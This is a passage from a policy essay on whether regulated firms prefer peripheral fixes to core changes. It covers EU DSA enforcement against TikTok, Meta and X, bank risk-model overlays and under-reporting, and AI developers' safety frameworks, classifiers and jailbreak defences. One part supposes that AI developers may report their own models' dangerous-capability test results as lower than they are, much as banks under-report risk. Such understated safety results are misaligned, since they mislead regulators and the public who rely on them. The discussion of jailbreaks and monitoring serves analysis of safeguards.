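TikTok rejected both sets of findings. In February, it told Gizmodo that the Commission had presented a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, and promised to challenge the findings by every means available. In November, it called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they "distort our platform's architecture". It also said it had a strong record of protecting its community and gave users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

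The statement doesn't identify the errors, but the point about architecture could be important. A Commission official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Investigators can see from a feed that similar videos keep appearing, but it is harder to tell which signal causes this. If viewing time counts for less than the Commission believes, removing that signal might make the feed worse without making it less repetitive. TikTok would then have a good case against that remedy.

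TikTok would have a weaker case against the finding on effectiveness, which depends on what users see. To rebut it, TikTok could publish how often users see repeated videos on sensitive themes with and without its measures. A company that keeps such data private can hardly complain that a regulator has misunderstood its system. However, TikTok can give the data to the Commission confidentially as part of its defence, so its public silence doesn't prove that it has no answer.

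Meta can also dispute the legal basis of the findings. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) described it as contestable and said the decision made more sense as strategy and symbolism. The DSA doesn't ban infinite scroll or autoplay, and it lets firms choose their own measures, so Meta could argue that the Commission is replacing a lawful choice with its own preferred design. The Commission's best reply is that the measures must also be effective, so a firm can't keep choosing tools that barely reduce use. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court may eventually have to decide between them.

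### What platforms have withdrawn or redesigned

The Commission's quickest success concerned TikTok Lite, a smaller version of TikTok's app. In April 2024, TikTok launched a rewards programme on it in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because TikTok had not assessed the programme's risks before launching it, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, and the Commission made these commitments binding in August.

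Withdrawing the programme removed a strong incentive for compulsive use and changed the basic design, but the commitments didn't require TikTok to alter its recommender system. TikTok also had little to lose, since the programme was only weeks old and ran in two EU countries, so its quick withdrawal fits the cost argument.

The main TikTok investigation has taken far longer. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission opened it on 19 February 2024. It issued its findings on the For You feed more than two and a half years later, and TikTok could keep earning money from the existing feed in the meantime. Dittmer argues that the DSA is enforced slowly because it depends on platforms' own reports, which leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear enough standards.

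TikTok settled one part of that investigation in December 2025 by making binding commitments on advertising transparency, Bot Mutiny reports. Those commitments don't settle the complaints about the feed. TikTok has also settled a case in Alabama, but EU officials told Martin that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as their own findings.

X's case reached a final decision, though on different grounds. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The fine was for the deceptive design of X's blue checkmarks for supposedly verified accounts, defects in its public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. X then had 90 working days to submit an action plan for the archive and data access, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

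The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026. The plan includes more filters for searching advertisements, search results that appear directly in the archive, and more information about each advertisement, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan and must undergo an independent external audit. None of these measures changes how X ranks posts, but the fine didn't concern ranking, so this isn't evidence that X avoided changing it.

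After the Commission found that X had breached the DSA, X drafted the plan for ending the breach. The European Board for Digital Services considered the plan inadequate overall, but the Commission accepted it, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The same procedure applies when a very large platform breaches its DSA duty to mitigate risks. If the Commission confirms its findings against TikTok or Meta, that firm will also draft the first plan, and it could offer less than the changes in the table.

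The size of the fine a firm expects will affect how much it offers to change. Meta's maximum fine would exceed $12 billion, according to Hajdari in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*. The first two DSA fines were far smaller, at €120 million for X and €200 million for Temu. They involved other companies and other conduct, so they are a poor guide to what Meta would pay. But a firm that expected a fine as small as those would have much less reason to accept an expensive redesign.

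### What the internal documents add

The Commission's findings on effectiveness are more credible than similar criticism from campaigners because it has access to internal documents. It can ask a platform for figures on how many people dismiss a reminder and how long they keep scrolling afterwards. According to Martin, officials also said that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments.

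Avoidance requires a firm to have known about the risk and to have rejected a workable change to its core model because of the cost. The Commission's public summaries don't describe such a decision. The unpublished files might, but the Commission can find a measure ineffective without proving why the firm chose it.

A separate internal TikTok review, which Bloomberg obtained, is an example of what those files could contain. Martin writes that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

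Firms use control groups to measure the effect of a change, so TikTok may well have had the kind of comparison that is missing from its public risk reports. TikTok withheld the changes from only a minority of users, so the review doesn't show that it rejected them because of cost. But TikTok has so many users that a far smaller control group could have given it a precise answer, which raises the question of why the group was so large.

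### The trouble with hand-picked cases

The Commission investigates platforms it suspects of a breach, and Slaughter and May describe persuasive design as one of its enforcement priorities, so it was likely to find platforms with engaging feeds and weak safeguards.

The Commission's three sets of findings can't show how common weak peripheral fixes are among the 28 designated services. If only 8 services relied on such fixes and the Commission investigated three of those 8, it would find weak fixes every time, just as it could if 25 services relied on them. The actual evidence is even weaker than three separate cases would be, because the findings concern only two companies, and two of the three sets come from the same investigation of TikTok.

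The selection can also leave out firms that behaved better. A platform that changed its ranking before anyone complained would be less likely to attract an investigation, and without one its core change would not appear in the Commission's findings. But a platform that has not been investigated may still be investigated later. Officials told Martin that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes and that they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok".

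The Commission could estimate how common the pattern is by choosing ten designated services at random and demanding the same internal records from each, including records of ranking changes the firm tested but didn't launch.

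## What banks do when their risk models fall short

Bank supervisors already collect the kind of records the European Commission would need to compare platforms. They can check a bank's predicted losses against its actual losses, and they can ask dozens of banks the same questions at once. Banks also face much the same choice as platforms. When an internal model underestimates a risk, the bank can correct the model, or leave it alone and add an overlay, an amount set by judgement, to the result.

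### From default risk to required capital

A bank estimates what it will lose on a group of loans by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the chance that a borrower stops paying within a year. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover, for instance when the borrower's building sells for less than the loan. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default. On €10 billion of loans with a 2% default probability and a 40% loss given default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × €10 billion, or €80 million.

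IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, requires banks to set money aside for expected losses before borrowers default. This *provision* reduces the bank's profit. Suppose a bank's model estimates a loss of €80 million, but managers think higher energy prices will push it up to €100 million. They can add an overlay of €20 million to the model's estimate, or they can recalibrate the model so that the average default probability rises to 2.5%. With €10 billion in loans and 40% of the amount owed lost on default, the recalibrated model gives 0.025 × 0.40 × €10 billion = €100 million.

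The overlay and the recalibration produce the same provision, but they may affect lending differently. Suppose the bank also uses these estimates to screen loan applications and rejects any company with a default probability above 3%. A company at 2.6% gets its loan. If the recalibration raises every estimate by a quarter, the company moves to 3.25% and the bank rejects it. That recalibration keeps borrowers in the same order of risk. One that gave more weight to energy costs would also reorder them, and a glassmaker might start paying a higher interest rate than a software firm that used to look riskier. The overlay doesn't affect loan approvals or interest rates, because the bank adds it to the total provision and not to any borrower's estimate.

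Recalibration can also raise the bank's required capital. Provisions cover expected losses, while capital covers losses beyond that. For corporate loans, the Basel formula uses the bank's estimates to calculate the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. It then subtracts the expected loss and adjusts for the loans' remaining term. The table shows the formula's results for the €10 billion of loans, assuming they have 2.5 years left and every borrower has the average default probability.

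| | Original model | With €20 million overlay | Recalibrated to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | €80 million | €100 million | €100 million |
| Default probability available for lending decisions | 2% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Minimum capital, if the same estimate feeds the capital model | €817 million | €817 million | €869 million |

The recalibration therefore requires about €52 million more capital, in addition to the €20 million of provisions. In practice, a bank may use different estimates for its accounts and its capital, so it can sometimes recalibrate one without the other. But where the two share an estimate, the bank has a financial reason to prefer the overlay, in addition to avoiding the work of changing the model.

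### How much banks rely on overlays

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked 51 of them in November 2022 and again a year later how they provide for risks with little historical data, such as climate change, energy shortages and geopolitical conflict. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports the results. The banks aren't a random sample, because the ECB chose them partly using a benchmark of provisioning quality and partly for geographical balance. But they make up almost half of the banks it supervises directly, so this evidence is much broader than the three sets of findings about two platform companies.

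Overlays accounted for roughly a quarter of the provisions on performing loans, which borrowers are still repaying. Depending on the risk, between 53% and 76% of the banks covered it with an overlay. Only 2% to 10% relied solely on an *in-model adjustment*, which the bank makes before or while the model runs. Some of these adjustments are core changes, such as altering the model's calibration. Others only override an input, such as a forecast of economic growth, without changing how the model treats it.

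Another 12% to 21% of the banks relied mainly on the older part of their models that links defaults to the general economy. The ECB objects because a trade war might bankrupt exporters without reducing a country's total output, and a model based only on total output would miss those bankruptcies.

Banks often describe overlays as temporary, according to *IFRS 9 Implementation by EU institutions*, a summary of European Banking Authority work by the consultancy Management Solutions. But the ECB found no visible downward trend in overlays' share of provisions. The ECB considers this plausible, because new risks keep appearing and its own pressure on banks to provide for them may have kept overlays high. The share can remain stable even when banks replace many individual overlays, for example one for the pandemic with one for energy prices. To find out whether banks use overlays to put off fixing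 their models, a supervisor would need to know how long each overlay lasts for the same risk.

More recent evidence is mixed. In early 2026, some European banks still had top-level adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak, according to *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) by d-fine, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject. That is a large fall, but the adjustments are still substantial so long after the peak. d-fine adds that the ECB has made provisions for novel risks a priority for 2026 to 2028.

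In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, asks banks in its *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (2025) to make sure that their *post-model adjustments*, the British term for overlays and similar corrections, cover all the risks their models miss. It also asks them to deliver plans for rebuilding models so that they depend less on large adjustments. These plans run over several years and address limitations that the regulator calls longstanding. Banks had made less progress on models of corporate loans than on models of household loans.

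Banks did reduce some overlays. They had added money in case inflation left households unable to afford their repayments, and they cut that amount as the shock to incomes took effect across much of their lending. An overlay can therefore disappear because the risk has passed, even if nobody has improved the model.

### When an overlay is the better fix

Banks build credit models from data on past defaults. If none of a bank's borrowers has ever faced a very high carbon price, the bank has no defaults from which to estimate the effect. For risks with too little data, the ECB, as supervisor, prefers an overlay to putting a guess into the core model, because the guess would damage a model that works well for ordinary risks. It considers ignoring the risk worst of all. The bank must still use a sound method for the overlay, such as simulating how higher costs would affect each type of borrower.

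Unlike the platforms, a bank with no relevant data can reasonably say that changing its core model wouldn't have worked as well as the overlay, so choosing the overlay isn't avoidance.

Banks can also add an overlay in time for their next accounts, while the British plans for rebuilding models take years. Overlays became common during the pandemic, when health restrictions threatened borrowers who had been sound a few months earlier.

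Slow approval is another reason, at least for the models that set required capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German supervisors approved these models after 2007. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors withheld approval until they trusted the model, which often meant waiting for more data, and they lacked the resources to examine every model at once. The British regulator aims to decide on model changes faster in 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Prudential Regulation Authority Supervisory Priorities 2026*, so it seems to accept that approvals take too long.

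Banks generally don't need this permission to change provisioning models, so a bank can't cite approval delays as the reason for an overlay in its accounts unless it also uses the model to calculate its capital requirements.

### Overlays that don't reach individual loans

IFRS 9 divides performing loans into two stages. For a Stage 1 loan, the provision covers only the losses the bank expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2, and the provision must cover expected losses over its remaining life. For a €1 million loan with five years left, a 2% chance of default each year and a 40% loss given default, the 12-month expected loss is €8,000. Over five years the chance of default is about 9.6%, so the lifetime expected loss is about €38,000, leaving aside repayments and discounting.

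A bank that thinks a risk is serious enough for an overlay should also consider whether that risk justifies moving some loans to Stage 2. Only 49% of the banks told the ECB that their overlays and in-model adjustments had any effect on staging, up from 43% a year earlier. The ECB calls it a contradiction to include a risk in total provisions but ignore it when classifying loans. It found that banks with this weakness had set aside less money relative to their loans and had moved fewer loans to Stage 2. The ECB thinks the weak methods lead to lower provisions, though safer borrowers could also explain the difference.

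Managers may also use overlays to make profits look steadier, regardless of risk, by setting aside extra money in good years and releasing it in bad ones. In line with this, banks with higher profits before provisions tended to have larger overlays relative to their loans at the end of 2023, while the provisions from their models showed no such link. If the reason were that profitable banks charge high interest to risky borrowers and so need more provisions, the provisions from their models should have been higher too.

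This gives managers a reason to keep overlays, because an overlay is easier to raise or lower at will than the output of an approved model. The ECB doesn't treat it as an argument against overlays in general. A third of the banks lacked a sound process for handling the relevant information and relied too much on purely subjective judgement.

### Evidence that banks report too little risk

So far, overlays seem to reflect both sensible caution and convenience. Studies of the models themselves reflect less well on how banks behave when their capital requirements depend on their own estimates.

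Behn and colleagues treated Germany's introduction of internal models as an experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 large ones chose the new approach. Supervisors approved one portfolio at a time, so each of these banks had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own default estimates and others that were still under the older fixed weights. The bank had to report a default probability for both kinds of loan.

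Suppose a company borrowed from two of the 45 banks in the same year, and only the first bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement. Both were estimating the same company's chance of default, so their answers should have been similar. On average, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. If the second bank put the probability at 1%, the first would typically report between 0.71% and 0.78%. For a typical borrower, the lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

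The lower estimates were also wrong. Between 2008 and 2012, the banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8% for the loans under internal models, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on these loans than on the others, which suggests they knew about the risk.

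Worse models don't seem to explain the gap. Banks had to begin with the portfolios where they had the most data and the best models, and the approved models distinguished better between borrowers who defaulted and those who didn't. The gap was also widest where a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital, and banks short of capital tended to report lower figures for the same company.

Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in an existing borrower's estimated default risk once the estimate started to affect capital requirements, so banks don't seem to have edited their models to produce lower numbers for old customers. But among loans under internal models, banks underestimated the 2010 default rate by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare the effect to Goodhart's law,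 the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who doubts a company's managers has less reason to record those doubts if doing so makes the loan more expensive for the bank.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, made a similar comparison in the United States. They used what 15 banks reported to regulators between 2010 and 2013 about the same syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities. The difference between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

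Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, because a bank with little capital might just be more optimistic than its rivals. The link between less capital and lower estimates remained. Estimates from banks with less capital were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans. Some of the 15 banks were still testing their models and hadn't started using them to calculate required capital, so a low estimate didn't immediately reduce the capital they needed.

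Banks also disagree for reasons other than this incentive. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large US banks and found substantial differences in their default estimates, but only a few banks had consistently high or low estimates. *Banking on Disagreement*, a later study of syndicated loans by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such differences to banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

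*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studies trading, where mistakes come to light much sooner. A bank reports its *value at risk*, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Its required capital is a multiple of that figure, starting at three. A bank that reports €50 million when the true figure is €60 million needs €150 million of capital instead of €180 million. The bank benefits immediately, but regulators may later raise the multiple, up to a maximum of four, if its losses exceed the reported figure too often.

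Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from large US, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but it was only 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. Banks had 1.17 more breaches in a quarter when their equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of it.

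The same pattern would appear if banks' models happened to fail just when the banks lost money. To deal with this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. Up to four breaches in a year bring no extra penalty, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and can raise the multiple. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, but after the fifth it has already incurred much of the penalty, and further under-reporting adds less to it. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it, although a model's quality is unlikely to change so sharply between the fourth breach and the fifth.

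A single bank's breaches are much weaker evidence. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, the Federal Reserve raised JPMorgan's multiple after a series of breaches. Bankers blamed market volatility caused by tariffs, and people familiar with the bank pointed out that the number of breaches automatically determines the increase.

### Which model changes banks make willingly

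Banks will put a lot of effort into their core models when they expect to need less capital as a result. The 45 German banks had to build costly risk-management systems and have supervisors certify them. In return, they got slightly lower capital requirements on average, and they wanted to move every portfolio to their own models as soon as possible. They then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept the fixed weights.

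The ECB observes that a bank's provisions tend to rise as it gathers more information about possible losses, so banks have a natural incentive not to improve their provisioning models. Banks acted faster when the ECB pressed them directly. After it sent individual recommendations, the share of banks providing for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55% in a year, mostly through overlays.

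This asymmetry supports the cost argument. It also shows that banks resist changes to a core model that cost them money, rather than disliking all such changes. The comparison is imperfect because adopting an internal model for capital is a bigger step than adding one risk to a provisioning model, and data on the new risks really are scarce.

None of the three studies of under-reporting observed a bank rewriting a model to save capital. Begley and colleagues came closest, finding that when banks had less equity, their reported value at risk responded less to recent market swings. This suggests that the banks chose more convenient assumptions about volatility. But a bank can also lower an estimate without changing the model. German loan officers could overwrite a default probability that they considered unreasonable, and supervisors could ask for a revised model if officers did this too often.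 Some of the under-reporting might therefore have come from changes outside the core model. The rule on overwriting is useful because it treats frequent corrections as evidence that the model needs work.

### Stress tests and changes to the lending itself

Stress tests provide the best evidence against the idea that banks prefer superficial fixes. Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has tested whether large US banks would have enough capital after a severe recession. A poor result can stop a bank from paying dividends as planned.

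In *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found that the tested banks reduced their supply of credit, particularly to relatively risky borrowers. The evidence didn't support the opposite possibility they considered, that banks would lend more to risky borrowers who pay high rates.

*Stress tests and small business lending* (Cortes, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) followed banks' lending to small firms from 2012 to 2015. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?*, the study measured how much the tests affected each bank by the fall in capital that each year's test projected. The most affected banks moved credit from riskier markets to safer ones and raised interest rates on small loans. In risky markets, they mostly lent less where they had no branches, and mostly charged more where they had branches and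 so knew the borrowers better.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (2021) describes a similar result from data on individual loans. Banks that did badly in the test changed their portfolios to look more like those of banks that did well. They cut the kinds of loans that performed poorly under the test but did not make more of the kinds that performed well, so total credit could fall. Cortes and colleagues found no fall in total small-business credit, perhaps because other lenders stepped in. If so, some of the risk moved to those lenders.

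These banks went further than changing the core model. They changed the lending that creates the risk, whereas recalibrating the model would only have measured that risk better. They probably did this because the Federal Reserve calculated the losses with its own models. A bank couldn't improve its result by adjusting its own estimates, so it had to raise capital or hold fewer risky loans. The third premise of the cost argument, that regulators can check whether a measure exists more easily than what effect it has, was much weaker here.

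The same approach probably made some sound small businesses pay more for loans or find another lender. And if every bank adjusts its loans to suit the same test, a shock that the test doesn't cover could hurt them all at once.

### Current guidance on failing models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that had been the main US guidance on bank models. Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model that no longer performs as expected "may warrant overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment", depending on the bank's own policy. The agencies don't rank these options or set a deadline for replacing an overlay with a better model.

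The new guidance suggests compensating controls for one situation. If a bank urgently needs a model that it hasn't finished checking, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, also warned that cautious add-ons could discourage a bank from improving the model itself, but the new guidance omits this warning.

The guidance on model risk also has little force. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies behind the guidance. The agencies expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they leave out generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing quickly. According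 to the bulletin, they also plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

British supervisors have been more demanding. In draft principles on model risk, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) wanted exceptions for using a model to be temporary and to come with post-model adjustments. If a model's performance fell below set thresholds, the regulator expected the bank to use remedies such as recalibrating or redeveloping the model. It issued its final principles in 2023, and auditors' reports suggest that banks will need several years to meet them fully.

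### How far the comparison with AI holds

A bank's credit model measures a risk that exists mostly outside it. If the model's estimate is €20 million too low and the bank sets aside another €20 million, that money will absorb losses just as well as if a better model had produced the right figure. A platform's ranking model, by contrast, helps to create the risk, so raising the risk rating in the platform's annual report does nothing for a teenager whose feed is full of dieting videos. Overlays can therefore completely fix one part of what a credit model is for, which is making sure the bank sets aside enough money for losses, and heavy use of them is poor evidence that firms choose measures that don't work.

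A credit model is more like a ranking system when a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan, because its scores then help determine what happens next. If the model underestimates risk, the bank may make more bad loans, and adding an overlay to the total won't prevent that.

The under-reporting studies are most relevant to the tests that AI developers run on their own models. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a low result can save a developer from adding costly safeguards, much as a low default probability saves a bank capital. The bank evidence suggests that such results are least trustworthy when the developer is under financial pressure. It also suggests having several organisations test the same model separately to check whose results are consistently low.

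AI regulators will find it harder than bank regulators do to prove that a risk estimate was wrong. Behn and colleagues could compare predictions with outcomes for about 66,000 lending relationships in 2008 alone, and trading losses can expose a bad estimate the next day. A developer that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe may never see one, and the lack of a catastrophe wouldn't show that its estimate was right. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, add that financial markets work within fairly well-defined rules and quantities, while AI systems are more opaque and can change the conditions they respond to. A regulator could still copy the stress tests used for banks where it can measure the risk itself, as with a chatbot's answers to dangerous requests.

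## What AI developers do about dangerous or harmful model behaviour

A chatbot's answers to dangerous requests are easier to test than a feed's effect on teenagers, and the largest AI developers have built their safety policies around such tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model needs. Each developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and chooses the safeguards itself.

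These companies also retrain their models constantly, so one core change is weak evidence of whether a developer avoids changing the core model. The narrower question is whether developers will give up some useful capability to make a model safer.

### How a safety framework works

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and one with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat.

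Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with cutoffs it set in advance. It may follow up with slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold. If it has, a report lists the ways the model could cause harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

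OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU law, sets a threshold for biology. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI could respond by training the model to refuse such requests, putting a classifier in front of it, or offering it only to vetted laboratories.

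Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold that models are meant to reach before the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google makes a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it to the public.

OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Training a model to refuse therefore can't keep it below the capability threshold at which more safeguards are required. Removing the capability, for example by filtering the training data, could keep the model below that threshold and so reduce the safeguards the developer needs, much as a bank with safer loans needs less capital. This gives developers some reason to change the core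 model if the capability is worth less to them than the safeguards would cost.

OpenAI states in its framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability", and asks the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. That is reasonable for biology, where knowledge that could be misused can also help people make vaccines. But it also favours measures that preserve a model's capabilities before anyone has compared the options for that model.

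### Which safeguards change the model

The three frameworks list both core changes and peripheral fixes, but not in equal numbers. The table uses the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

| Developer | Named safeguards that change the model | Named safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to refuse high-risk tasks; filtering training data; unlearning; adversarial training; training to follow instructions and avoid unnecessary risk | Monitoring by other models; blocking requests and accounts; identity checks; staged release; limits on tools and internet access; human approval of actions; security for the weights |
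| Google | Safety post-training; alignment training | Monitoring; account moderation; detecting and patching jailbreaks; user verification; bug bounties; limits on what the model can access; security for the weights |
| Anthropic | None in its table of planned safeguards | Classifiers; access controls for trusted users; bug bounties; threat intelligence; monitoring of internal development; security for the weights |

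*Unlearning* means removing specific knowledge after training, and *adversarial training* means training a model on attempts to trick it. A *jailbreak* is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to report one. Patching a jailbreak could involve retraining the model, so Google's entry may understate how much it changes the core model.

Activation steering, one of the items on OpenAI's list, is hard to classify because it alters the model's internal activity while the model is producing an answer but does not change the learned parameters or the training objective. It is therefore a peripheral fix under the objective and parameter tests.

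Anthropic's cell is empty, but the company was already training its models to refuse dangerous requests before it added the safeguards in the table. Its policy also includes checks for training data or methods that conflict with the published constitution for its models, and a failed check could lead to a change to the core model. Still, most of the safeguards Anthropic promises to add when a model becomes more dangerous are outside the model.

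The mitigations OpenAI lists depend on where the danger comes from. OpenAI relies on refusals, monitoring and access controls to deal with malicious users, but puts more weight on training the model to follow instructions and hold to human values when the model itself might act harmfully. A model that follows instructions better is also easier to sell, so under the cost argument we would expect developers to show little resistance to that change to the core model.

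A published list of techniques shows what a developer is considering, not what it has done. OpenAI says its examples aren't a checklist and that many of the techniques need more research.

### What the wider advice recommends

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* counted the 831 measures in its database by type, which gives a rough idea of what governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed.

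| Type of measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model alignment | 9 | 1% |
| Model safety engineering | 38 | 5% |
| Data governance | 57 | 7% |
| Content controls, access management, staged release, monitoring after release, and security | 135 | 16% |
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% |
| Everything else, such as documentation and board oversight | 340 | 41% |

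The first type is the closest to a list of core changes. The next two are mixed, since safety engineering can include filters and data governance includes privacy rules. Even if every measure in these three types were a core change, the total would be 104, or about one in eight measures. The fourth row, which groups five types of mostly peripheral measures, has 135.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* cautions that the number of times a measure appears doesn't show how important it is or how many developers have adopted it. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 entries, so the totals depend heavily on how those documents divide up the subject.

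The count is mainly a reason to be cautious about inferring developers' motives. Most of these documents came from bodies that don't sell AI models and lose no revenue when a developer retrains one. If these bodies also wrote mostly about oversight, testing and monitoring, a similar list from a developer isn't enough to show that it was protecting its profits.

### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

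In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model needed them, but when it launched the previous model, it had said that the next one might. Earlier models had relied on refusal training and more basic security.

Anthropic mainly added classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also began paying outsiders to look for weaknesses in the classifiers, and set up further monitoring to catch jailbreaks after they happen. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. These controls matter because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

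Anthropic kept the core change it had already made and added peripheral fixes around it. This is the order we would expect from the cost argument, and Anthropic described the extra computing cost as moderate. But Anthropic also had a technical reason. When someone finds a new jailbreak, it can quickly generate similar examples and train a new classifier on them without changing the main model. Since refusal training can be shallow, more of it might not have worked as well. The episode shows a preference for peripheral fixes, but it doesn't meet the conditions for avoidance.

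Anthropic accepted some loss of usefulness, acknowledging that the classifiers may block legitimate questions. A biologist whose question goes unanswered is affected in much the same way whether a classifier or the model's training was responsible. But a classifier is easier to adjust afterwards, and the company can exempt trusted users who need the blocked material for legitimate work while keeping the filter on for everyone else. This would be harder if the company had removed the knowledge from the model.

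### Restricted access and rerouting

Anthropic gave up much more in April 2026, when it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed this decision to a large increase in capabilities. It offered the model only to a limited set of partners in a programme for defending computer systems.

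Withholding its most capable model from most customers was an expensive peripheral fix for Anthropic, at least in the short run, because it had already built the model and was forgoing those sales. Premise 1 of the cost argument therefore needs to allow that a peripheral fix can cost more than retraining when the fix is to withhold a product.

Removing the model's hacking ability would have made it less useful to the partners, who needed that ability to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic kept the capability and limited the number of users, which makes sense when the dangerous and valuable uses depend on the same skill.

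Two months later, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. It replaced the broad restriction on access with a much narrower one, sending some requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable's answers. An Anthropic representative acknowledged that the safeguards might at first catch some harmless requests, but the 95% figure doesn't show how many.

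When a safeguard wrongly flags a harmless question, rerouting it to another model hurts the user less than blocking it. Suppose Fable answers 80% of a harmless group of biology questions correctly and the Opus model answers 70%. Rerouting one of these questions to Opus lowers the user's chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, whereas blocking it leaves the user with no answer. A developer can therefore set the safeguard to catch more requests without annoying customers as much, which makes this peripheral fix even more attractive than removing the knowledge from Fable.

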